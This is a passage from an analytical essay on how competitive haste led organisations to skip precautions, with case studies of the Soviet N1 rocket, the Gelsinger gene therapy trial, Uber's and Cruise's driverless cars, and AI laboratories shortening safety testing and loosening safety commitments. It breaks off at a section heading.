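To land on the Moon, the Soviet Union needed a rocket comparable to the Saturn V. It began serious work on the N1 for a landing about four years after the Americans began work on their rocket, and with much less money. Korolev had quarrelled over fuel with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading rocket-engine designer, who refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, an aircraft-engine designer with little experience of rockets, whose engines were so small that the first stage needed 30. A rival bureau under Vladimir Chelomei was also competing for the same lunar work and money.

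Before each Saturn V flew, NASA fired its first stage on the ground with all five engines running. Soviet engineers never did this with the N1. Its first stage was too large to transport from a factory, so workers assembled it at the launch site, and a test stand big enough to hold it down would have been expensive and slow to build. Leonid Voskresensky, Korolev's deputy for testing, argued for one anyway. Korolev overruled him, expecting to find the faults in flight, as his bureau had done with earlier missiles. That was reasonable for small missiles that could be replaced quickly, but each N1 took months to prepare, and an explosion could destroy the launch pad.

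Engineers could not test each engine before launch either, because some parts could be used only once. They fired a sample from each batch and installed the others untested.

The N1 flew four times, always without a crew, and its first stage failed every time.

| Launch | Length of flight | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | Just over a minute | A fire broke out near the engines, and the control system shut them all down |
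| 3 July 1969 | Less than half a minute | An engine exploded at lift-off, and the rocket fell back and destroyed its pad |
| 27 June 1971 | About 50 seconds | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up |
| 23 November 1972 | 107 seconds | Fire and an explosion followed the planned shutdown of the six central engines |

RussianSpaceWeb's *Soviet Moon rocket plunges to the ground after a minute in flight* notes that the builders did not give up hope after the first crash. They tried again less than five months later, 13 days before Apollo 11 was due to leave for the Moon. daviddarling.info's *N 1* calls this second launch a last-ditch effort and attributes the rocket's explosion to debris that an engine had sucked in from the oxygen tank.

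Firing the complete stage on a ground test stand would probably have exposed the faults behind the first failure, and perhaps the second and fourth, so engineers could have repaired them before they caused very expensive crashes. It might well have missed the 1971 roll, which came from how exhaust gases flowed around the base of the rocket in flight.

The N1 rocket is the clearest case in the Moon race of a skipped test helping to ruin a programme's chance of success. Still, the Soviet Union would probably have lost the race anyway. By July 1969, it had not yet flown its lunar lander even in Earth orbit, and a perfect N1 could hardly have overtaken Apollo 11. The N1's failures used up the time and political support needed to land cosmonauts later. The test stand was missing partly because of haste and partly because Korolev lacked money.

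In May 1974, the government dismissed Mishin and gave his bureau to Glushko, whose refusal had led to the N1's 30 small engines. Glushko stopped work on the N1 at once, although two more rockets were nearly ready, with improved engines that could be test-fired on the ground and then used in flight. Mishin insisted that the N1 would be fully operational in less than two years. The government formally cancelled the programme in 1976. In his introduction to Chertok's *Rockets and People* (2011), the historian Asif Siddiqi writes that the failure led the Soviet Union to concentrate on space stations instead.

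## Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger, 1999

In September 1999, Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Teams that had no part in it also lost trials, volunteers and money, whereas the accidents of 1967 mainly delayed the space programmes that had them.

Gene therapy treats a disease by putting a working gene into a patient's cells. The gene usually travels inside a vector, most often a virus that scientists have altered so that it can't multiply.

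### Why cures seemed close

In September 1990, doctors at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, gave four-year-old Ashanthi DeSilva an infusion of her own white blood cells, to which they had added a gene she lacked. The idea was that if one faulty gene caused a disease, a working copy might cure it for life.

Other researchers then "rushed to get into the game", as Thompson (2000) put it in the magazine of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates American drug trials. They started more than 400 trials worldwide in ten years. In 1992, James Wilson treated a woman's dangerously high cholesterol and lowered it by 23 per cent. The University of Pennsylvania recruited him the next year to run a new gene therapy institute, which soon had more than 200 staff, according to Zimmer (2013).

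Cures were much further off than many people had thought. In December 1995, a panel reviewing the field for the NIH reported that no trial had definitively shown a benefit to patients, and that every available vector had shortcomings. DeSilva was doing well, but she was also taking a new drug that replaced her missing enzyme. French Anderson, one of the doctors who had treated her, told Thompson that after three or four years of enthusiasm, researchers realized "nothing was really working at the clinical level".

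The New York Times (1999) reported that Ronald Crystal and Jeffrey Isner, who were competing to be the first to grow new blood vessels around blocked ones, had not told the NIH about six deaths in their studies. Both men thought the patients had died of their existing illnesses. Universities also wanted income from patents. Steinbrook (2008), in *The Gelsinger Case*, quotes a Pennsylvania official as saying the university was "looking for some home runs".

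Wilson does not seem to have had a close rival working on the disease he chose, which was too rare to interest most companies. He was competing for recognition, which scientists need to win grants and promotion. In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, Wilson (2009) admitted that the pursuit of recognition influences scientists' priorities and decisions.

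### The trial

People with ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency lack a liver enzyme that helps the body remove ammonia. The ammonia builds up and can cause coma and brain damage, and about half of the children born with the disease live to the age of five. Wilson's team put a working OTC gene into an adenovirus, a type of virus that causes colds, and planned to infuse the modified virus into the artery that feeds the liver.

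The trial had six groups of three volunteers. Each group would get about three times the previous group's dose, up to 600 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight. The top dose was one-seventeenth of the dose at which an earlier vector had killed monkeys. The new vector had also been less toxic in mice, so the team thought the real safety margin was 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

The trial was only meant to find a safe dose, so nobody expected the volunteers to benefit. The team had considered treating newborns in crisis but chose adults with mild disease, partly because the parents of a dying baby could hardly consent freely. The NIH's advisory committee approved the plan by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions, at the same meeting where it heard the bleak review of the field. Some members had objected to exposing fairly healthy people to the risk and to infusing the virus directly into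 the liver.

Gelsinger controlled his illness with a strict diet and nearly 50 pills a day. He nearly died in December 1998 after he stopped taking the pills regularly. He knew the trial would not help him and took part to help sick babies.

Gelsinger received the highest dose on 13 September 1999. A woman given the same dose earlier had only a fever, flu-like symptoms and some temporary abnormalities in her lab results. About 18 hours after his infusion, Gelsinger became confused and jaundiced. His blood stopped clotting normally, his organs failed, and he died on 17 September.

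Gelsinger's immune system had reacted violently to the vector, probably to proteins in the virus's outer shell. Wilson's team came to suspect that an earlier infection with a similar virus had primed his immune system. This remains uncertain, because animals with earlier exposure did not react that much more strongly than others.

### What the regulator found

The trial's rules excluded anyone whose blood ammonia was 70 micromoles per litre or more. According to the FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002), one volunteer had levels of 114 three days before his infusion and 91 the day before. The FDA blacked out the names, but the details fit Gelsinger. Wilson had also agreed that men, who tend to have the disease more severely, would be treated last in each group of three, but Gelsinger was second in his group.

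The rules also required the team to stop if a single volunteer had a severe reaction. Two had severe rises in liver enzymes, a sign of liver damage, but the trial went on. The FDA acknowledged in an earlier letter, *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000), that Wilson had discussed some of the severe reactions with its staff, who let him enrol another volunteer after each report. But in August 1999, Wilson told the university's own review board that "all participants have remained well", although several had had severe reactions since his previous report to it.

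The consent form warned that liver inflammation could threaten a volunteer's life, but did not mention that monkeys had died. In late 1998, a monkey that received the trial's vector developed a clotting disorder, and researchers had to kill two others that had received related vectors. These experiments used much higher doses than the volunteers received, and Wilson's team decided that the results added nothing new and could be left for the next annual report. In his retrospective, Wilson accepted that the decision was his and drew this rule from it: "If you think about reporting – then do so!"

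Wilson and his family also held 30 per cent of Genovo, a company that had rights to his discoveries and gave his institute more than $4 million a year. The consent form disclosed a financial interest in one sentence, with no figures. When another company bought Genovo in 2000, Wilson's share was worth about $13.5 million on paper, though the price later collapsed. He denied that money had affected any decision about patients, but later accepted that nobody could rule out that it had.

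The Justice Department accused the university, a Washington children's hospital and the three lead researchers of making false statements. *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2005) reports that the two institutions paid just over $1 million in total and that Wilson accepted restrictions on his research with people for at least five years. None of them admitted wrongdoing.

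### How much of this was haste?

The trial was slow by the usual standards of a rush. Wilson's team took almost two and a half years to treat 18 people, and it waited between volunteers. The FDA received a summary of the results before each increase in dose.

The clearest sign of hurry dates from early 1998. On 23 February, the FDA told the team to wait at least 30 days between volunteers to see whether any anaemia cleared up. On 9 March, the team treated a volunteer only 14 days after the previous one. The FDA dropped this charge from its 2002 notice, so Wilson may have had a good answer to it. The incident had no known connection with Gelsinger's death.

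Gelsinger's own enrolment is more ambiguous evidence of rushing. Thompson reports that he replaced a volunteer who had dropped out. Waiting for his ammonia to fall, or for a woman to fill the second place, would have delayed the trial, and suitable volunteers were hard to find. But a team with no competitors would also have been reluctant to send home a willing volunteer who had flown in from Arizona. Wilson said that ammonia fluctuates in people with this disease and that the doctors did not think Gelsinger's level mattered, although the rules made no such allowance.

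High ammonia is not known to have caused the immune reaction either. If the team had applied the ammonia limit strictly, Gelsinger might have received the same dose a few weeks later. Stopping the trial after the earlier severe reactions would have been more likely to save him. So would telling him about those reactions and about the monkeys, since he might then have refused.

Wilson blamed many of the failures on a lack of staff. Each research nurse looked after as many as three trials, and at most seven people checked whether up to seven trials were following the rules. He concluded that "we should not have proceeded if the resources were insufficient". The institute seems to have opened trials faster than it could supervise them, which is a kind of haste even if each trial moved slowly. Haste less easily explains why the consent form left out the monkeys, because adding a sentence about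 them would have taken almost no time. But that sentence might have put off volunteers, which would have slowed the trial.

The biggest shortcut may have been the choice of virus, made before the trial began. Wilson's laboratory had also studied adeno-associated viruses (AAVs), which provoke a much weaker immune response than adenoviruses. Zimmer writes that Wilson set AAVs aside because they delivered genes less effectively. Developing them first might have saved Gelsinger's life, but it would have taken years, and nobody then knew that it would work.

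In a 2009 essay, Wilson warned stem cell researchers not to repeat gene therapy's "hyperaccelerated transition to the clinic". According to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), he attributed the rush to researchers' simplistic reasoning that the treatment ought to work, charities' hopes for cures, journalists who asked too few questions and investors who funded therapies without results behind them. This explanation conveniently spreads the blame, but it agrees with what the NIH's reviewers had said in 1995. In *Translating Stem Cell Therapy to the Clinic* (2009), Crystal, who had been racing to grow blood vessels, similarly warned stem cell researchers that getting such treatments to patients is "a lot harder than it looks".

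The case is therefore better evidence that people in the field rushed because success seemed near than that this trial's team did. Gene therapy researchers believed cures were imminent, so they began trials in patients before they understood the vectors they were using. It is much less certain that this belief also led Wilson's team to break its own rules. Studies of many drug approvals near deadlines are a better way to isolate the effect of time pressure.

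### How the damage spread

In January 2000, the FDA stopped all of the Pennsylvania institute's trials, and the institute closed in 2002. The agency also suspended two liver cancer trials by the drug company Schering-Plough, which had no known problem except that their methods resembled Wilson's. The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation halted two experiments and a Boston hospital halted its haemophilia studies to check for the same mistakes.

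Fewer people volunteered for trials too. An FDA official told Thompson that participation was "way down because the public is not sure what to make of this". The agency had begun random inspections covering 70 trials, which by then suggested that only one other programme was in trouble. But people deciding whether to join or invest in a trial can't easily tell careful teams from careless ones. After a death, their safest choice is to avoid all trials, so careful teams lose support too.

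Some of the suspicion was reasonable. About a quarter of the 372 American trials on the NIH's register used adenoviruses, so a danger in the virus could have affected all of those trials. Many other researchers had also broken the reporting rules. Distillations reports that 691 volunteers in gene therapy trials had died or fallen ill in the seven years before Gelsinger's death, and that researchers had promptly reported only 39 of the cases. Some of the volunteers were already very ill, so the treatments did not necessarily harm them.

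Zimmer reports that the number of American trials fell from 91 in 1999 to 34 in 2001. He calls these ongoing trials, but they were probably new ones, because the register lists far more trials than that. He also notes that the dotcom crash wiped out much of biotechnology's funding at about the same time, so Gelsinger's death does not explain the whole fall. The biochemist Jennifer Doudna, who later helped develop the gene-editing tool CRISPR, recalled that gene therapy mostly disappeared "for at least a decade" and that scientists avoided the term in grant applications.

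### The French leukaemia cases

In April 2000, doctors in Paris reported that gene therapy had restored the immune systems of four of the first five babies they had treated for a severe inherited immune deficiency. Within a few years, four of the ten children in the trial had developed leukaemia, and one of them died. The vector had inserted itself near genes that can cause cancer.

The leukaemias came too late to explain the fall in trials by 2001, but they must have made it harder for the field to recover. Gelsinger's body had reacted to a virus within hours, whereas the French vector permanently changed the children's cells and the harm took years to appear. Waiting a few more months before treating them would probably not have revealed the problem. The treatment had also worked, and without it the children faced a life-threatening disease.

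### Why the field recovered

In 2012, European regulators approved their first gene therapy, Glybera, for a rare disorder of fat metabolism. The first American approvals came in 2017, eighteen years after Gelsinger's death, and included a treatment for an inherited form of blindness.

Much of that wait would have happened anyway. *Why commercialization of gene therapy stalled* (Ledley, McNamee et al., 2013) found that the field had matured steadily since the 1980s, but that investors had put most of their money into techniques that were still immature. This mismatch might have delayed products even without an accident. Shanks (2013), in *Mistakes Were Made (by Geneticist James Wilson)*, also denied that Wilson had single-handedly destroyed gene therapy's prospects. The death probably deprived the field of several years of funding and talent, but it did not delay a nearly ready treatment by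 a decade.

Gelsinger's death also pushed some researchers towards safer methods. With a grant from a drug company, Wilson went back to AAVs, choosing to make safe vectors more efficient rather than efficient vectors safer. By 2005, his team had found about 300 new AAVs, some of them far better at reaching particular organs, and supplied them to other laboratories. Glybera used an AAV that Wilson had studied before Gelsinger's death. Other teams might have done this work even if Gelsinger had not died, since researchers were already reporting promising results with an AAV in haemophilia patients in June 2000.

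The field could recover from its failure because patients still needed treatment, other vectors were available, and scientists could return when funding did. BioCentury's *Gene therapy's coming of age* (2015) reported almost $6 billion of investment in 18 months, which some experts attributed mainly to excitement about gene editing and engineered immune cells. Researchers did not propose another gene therapy trial for OTC deficiency until 2016. In 2021, a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society described a trial in which some of the 11 participants had benefited and there had been no serious safety problems.

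## Driverless cars at Uber and Cruise, 2017 to 2024

Some driverless-car executives in the late 2010s thought the first company to succeed would take the whole market, whereas scientists competing for recognition, as Wilson was, can all get some of it. Uber and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), tried to get driverless taxis on the road quickly. Both had given up by the end of 2024, while Waymo, which began as Google's driverless-car project, was still expanding.

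### "Tied for first"

In August 2016, Uber announced a $300 million deal with Volvo and bought Otto, a self-driving truck start-up. Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, said that if Uber was not at least tied for first, the winner would launch a cheaper or better service and "Uber is no longer a thing", as Kokalitcheva reported in *Here’s Why Uber Is So Aggressive and In a Hurry* (2016). He admitted Uber was behind. Lyft, Uber's main American rival, argued that the market had room for more than one company.

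Kalanick was much clearer about what the winner would gain than about when driverless cars would arrive. In October 2016, he told a conference that driverless vehicles would not wipe out millions of jobs for a number of years, according to The Verge's *Uber CEO says self-driving cars won't replace human drivers* (2016). This doesn't quite contradict his hurry, because he could have thought that the first driverless taxis were close but that replacing most drivers would take much longer. Anyone who expects the winner to take everything will worry about a rival launching the first taxis.

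GM had bought Cruise earlier that year. In its annual report for 2022, GM told investors that Cruise aimed to offer its self-driving services "as soon as possible", but that the pace of its expansion would depend on safety. Companies usually promise both speed and safety, and such promises don't show which they would put first if the two conflicted.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system hit her at 39 mph and killed her. An Uber employee, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, was in the driver's seat.

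The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigated the collision and used the car's data to work out how its software had classified Herzberg as the car approached (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019).

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
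| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer round it |
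| 0.2 | Bicycle | An alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away. But each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for them.

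The software recognized an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for one second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason, which is also dangerous. In the previous 18 months, other drivers had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the software was driving. The operator was supposed to take over during the delay, but the system did not alert her until the delay ended.

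After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision completely, not if it would only make the crash less severe. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking without the delay would have cut the impact speed only from 39 mph to about 31, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. With the looser limit Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 22 mph.

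The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre's track tests also found that the standard car would have either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down a great deal.

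### One operator instead of two

Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. She was streaming a television show on her phone, and spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and back up one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

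Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the driver and took notes on a laptop about the software's performance. Uber then gave the driver a simplified version of that job, to be done on a tablet. Uber told the investigators that using one operator per car let it put more test cars on the road.

Uber's switch from two operators per car to one, which made testing faster, is the best evidence that haste led Uber to drop a precaution. The company may not have thought of the second operator as a precaution, since watching the road was not that person's job. But a second person in the car would have made it much harder for the operator behind the wheel to watch television.

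Operators also needed supervision, because people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails. This operator had driven the same route 73 times with the software in control. Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. When it did check, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them.

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without any experience in safety management.

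The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It cited other factors, including Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

The NTSB did not list competition or schedule pressure among its findings. Kalanick resigned in June 2017, before Uber removed the second operator, so his remarks are weaker evidence about that decision than they seem. Hiring a safety manager would hardly have slowed a company of that size, so haste explains the missing safety department less well than the missing second operator.

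### Uber's careful restart

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test eight days after the crash, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

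By then, Uber and Volvo had made their two braking systems work together, which took at most nine months. The new software also kept its record of an object when the classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the software recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and stopped the car in time. Uber could have made these changes before March 2018 if it had been willing to test more slowly.

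Uber expected to have a complete safety management system by 2024, but in December 2020 it sold the division to Aurora, another developer of driverless vehicles. The crash had kept the programme off the road for nine months, and it restarted very slowly, which must have hurt it. But Uber was losing a great deal of money and had other reasons to sell an expensive research project. The sale did not have to end the work, because Aurora could continue it.

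### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise began a driverless taxi service in San Francisco in September 2021 and started charging for rides the following June. At its height, it operated in San Francisco, Austin, Houston and Phoenix, according to Wessling's (2024) *GM will no longer fund Cruise’s robotaxi development*. It was also looking at Nashville, Japan and Dubai.

On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car then pulled forward about 20 feet towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it. Cruise later explained that the car did this because its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact.

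The Nissan's driver fled, and the police considered that driver most at fault. Cruise had not previously injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving. Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had predicted the paths of the Nissan and the woman but had not accounted for a possible collision between them.

It is hard to say whether haste contributed. Another year of testing might not have produced such an unusual chain of events. But the rule that made the car pull over was a design choice, and with more time someone might have asked what the car should do when a person is underneath it.

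### "Let the video speak for itself"

GM and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a state regulator and published it. The lawyers reconstructed the first night in detail.

Within minutes of the crash, Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but ended before the Cruise car dragged her. Early news stories mentioned only the Cruise car, and executives began correcting them. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, and one of the executives wrote that "we are under siege". The company had written procedures for a serious incident, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned them because they required too much manual work.

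A 45-second video of the dragging was ready by 2.14 am, but the system did not notify anyone until 6.28. At 3.45, Cruise's director of systems integrity worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman underneath and posted this to colleagues. By morning, more than 100 employees knew, including some who were about to brief officials.

Cruise staff decided to play the full video at these briefings and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody mentioned the dragging. Employees said they did discuss the dragging fully with the city's transport, police and fire departments. The federal road safety regulator received a copy of the video within hours.

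Cruise never told reporters about the dragging, and the video it showed them stopped just before its own car hit the woman. "We have no obligation to share anything with the press," a spokesman wrote to colleagues, according to Insurance Journal's *GM's Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess in Hopes of Returning to Roads* (2024).

On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. GM reported its quarterly earnings the same day (Fortune, 2024). The department said that Cruise had not told it about the dragging and that it had found out from another agency. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the financial regulator later opened investigations.

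Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound" and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. The firm did not find evidence that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. This conclusion needs some caution, because the firm was working for Cruise and GM, did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles had seen. The firm also did not examine whether Cruise's cars or safety procedures were good enough.

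### Did the silence cost more than the crash?

The direct cost of the crash was modest for a company of Cruise's size. The woman eventually left hospital, and Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. After the suspension, Cruise laid off a large part of its staff and replaced its senior managers.

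Cruise's failure to tell regulators everything on 3 October probably made the suspension longer and the other investigations more likely, so it may well have harmed the company more than the crash did. A regulator that believes a company has deceived it may not trust anything the company says about a repair, even if the company can fix the software fault in months. Full disclosure might still not have saved the permit. The car had dragged an injured person along the street, Cruise later had to recall its vehicles, and a regulator could reasonably have taken them off the road until Cruise fixed the fault.

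Mathews (2024) reported that GM executives insisted for more than a year that Cruise's taxis would soon be back. On 10 December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding them because of the time and money they would need and the growing competition. Shepardson and Eckert reported in *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* that GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise since 2016 and that the business was still losing money. GM moved Cruise's work to driver assistance in ordinary cars.

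GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, said that building and running a taxi service took "quite a bit of capital" (RetailWire, *General Motors Abandons Cruise Robotaxi Plans*, 2024). S&P Global's *General Motors plans to no longer fund Cruise’s robo-taxi development* reported that GM expected to save more than $1 billion a year and was trying to improve its cash flow. GM could have given these reasons even if the collision had never happened.

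Still, GM had accepted heavy losses for eight years while Cruise was growing. It was harder to keep paying for a company that had lost its permit and its managers while a competitor moved ahead. The suspension was probably not the only reason GM withdrew, but it seems to have made GM withdraw sooner. Cruise's cars could have kept improving, but the company lost the support of regulators and then of GM, which is the second of the three ways to lose.

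### Was Waymo careful, or just early?

Waymo is a counterexample to the idea that a company has to rush to stay competitive. A week before GM withdrew, Waymo announced that it would expand to Miami. Waymo moved more slowly, but that may not be why it succeeded.

But Waymo had started much earlier. In June 2016, Kalanick said that Google had been working on driverless cars for eight years, as quoted in the World Economic Forum's *Uber CEO Travis Kalanick* (2016). By his count, Google began about five years before Cruise's founders and seven years before Uber set up a group. Waymo opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, about 12 years after Google began. Cruise reached the same stage in San Francisco a year later, after eight years of work.

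Waymo also had a richer owner. Kalanick was worried about competing with Apple and Google, which had hundreds of billions of dollars in the bank, according to Business Insider's *Travis Kalanick on Uber's bet on self-driving cars*. Cruise was well funded too, with $10 billion, but its owner was a carmaker that needed to improve its cash flow and had less patience than Google's parent company, Alphabet.

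Waymo's early start and wealth may explain its caution, since a clear leader can be careful and still stay ahead, as in Armstrong's model. Uber knew it was behind. If it had tested as slowly as Waymo, it might have avoided killing Herzberg but still finished well behind.

Uber and Cruise both started later than Waymo, had less patient owners and moved faster, so comparing them with Waymo can't show which difference mattered most. To separate the effect of caution from Waymo's other advantages, we would need a company that had its early start and money but rushed, or one that started late with little money and took its time. The two companies do show that rushing to save time can cause delays. Uber's testing stopped for nine months after the crash, and Cruise lost its California permit while it was expanding.

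Waymo's safety record also needs careful reading, since Cruise's record with pedestrians looked excellent too until October 2023. In early 2016, one of Google's cars hit a bus at 2 mph. Nobody was hurt, but it was apparently the first crash that one of its prototypes had caused. Waymo has since published comparisons in which its cars injure people much less often per mile than human drivers do. These are the company's own studies, but they cover far more driving than Uber or Cruise ever did without a driver.

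In March 2026, according to Basenor's *Uber Co-Founder*, a vendor's blog post about his remarks, Kalanick called Waymo "obviously ahead" in putting cars on the road but thought it lacked scale, urgency and fierceness. He saw Tesla as a serious competitor with a different technical approach. Waymo's lead had not given it the whole market, ten years after Kalanick warned that anyone who came second would be finished. Uber had stopped trying to build driverless cars and was still in business as a taxi company.

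## AI laboratories under time pressure, 2023 to summer 2026

The leaders of the AI laboratories have been more willing to give dates than Kalanick was. In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he saw many trend lines running up to 2027, Mint reported. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, thought AI would match human capabilities within a decade, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said superintelligence was "in sight".

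By September 2026, some people thought AGI had arrived. Brockman launched GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", according to the Cyprus Mail. That same month, researchers warned that AGI could come in as few as three years, much sooner than they had believed. These people can't all mean the same thing by AGI, but they all treat it as close.

Opinion outside the laboratories has been much more divided. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, who on average gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the same question was asked a year earlier, the date was 2060. An estimate that moves 13 years in one year is not very reliable. Forecasters have also expected particular abilities to arrive later than they did. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked biologists and forecasters when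 AI would match a top team of virologists on a test. The typical biologist answered 2030 and the typical forecaster 2034, but OpenAI's o3 model could already do it.

The people who set the laboratories' schedules mostly believe that transformative AI is near, and they also have a financial reason to sound sure of it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. But executives do not seem to express this belief only to impress investors. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month, wrote that they often sound calmer in the press than in private.

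According to Mint, these people hurry despite their fears because each company is convinced that the others would continue if it stopped, and because each expects most of the benefits to go to whoever makes the breakthrough.

### Google's answer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within weeks, The New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023, the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to speed up its reviews of AI products and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing them.

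Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023. The New York Times reported the next month that two of Google's reviewers had tried to stop the launch because they thought Bard made false and dangerous statements. Their director, Jen Gennai, had changed their assessment before it went to senior managers. She said she had corrected some mistaken assumptions and added further risks, and that the reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead. Google said it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these debates.

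Google was plainly reacting to a rival, and the planned change to its reviews is good evidence that it loosened a precaution. It is weaker evidence that labs rush because transformative AI seems near, since Google's managers were worried about losing their search business to a chatbot and would have worried about that even if AGI were far away.

### A week to test a model

In July 2024, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of its model GPT-4o into a single week that May. Staff had sent invitations to the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI presented GPT-4o the day before the conference began.

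The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, including o3. Testers were given six months with GPT-4, released in 2023. The newspaper's sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automated tests can do a lot in a week, so the shorter period does not prove that OpenAI learned less about its models. But some dangers take time to find, partly because testers may need to learn how to get the most out of a model, and automating the routine questions doesn't always speed that up.

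The fall in OpenAI's testing time from six months to a few days is the closest thing to a comparison of the same company when AGI seemed far away and when it seemed close. But in those two years OpenAI also gained several strong competitors and began releasing models far more often, which would have shortened the tests even if nobody had changed their mind about AGI.

### Commitments that depend on rivals

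The same month, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards its models need. The new version added that OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

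In this case the stated reason is a rival, although OpenAI wrote the clause for the future and did not say that it had used it. The clause has some merit, because withholding a dangerous ability from one company's customers may protect nobody if that ability is already freely available. But two companies with the same clause could each lower their requirements in response to the other, even if each stayed slightly more careful than the system it was responding to.

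In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise that had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for the company to commit to this alone while its competitors pushed ahead.

Anthropic now publishes goals for its safety work. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* said that the company expected AI to improve rapidly and would have to become better prepared "quickly and dramatically" in areas such as security and alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). These goals may well produce more safety work than the old promise did. But Anthropic can carry on if it misses a goal, while the promise would have required it to stop.

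Anthropic's policy change is the best example of a laboratory dropping a precaution it had adopted and giving competition as the reason. The old policy had not yet required Anthropic to pause, so we can't point to a pause that the change prevented.

### Late and missing safety reports

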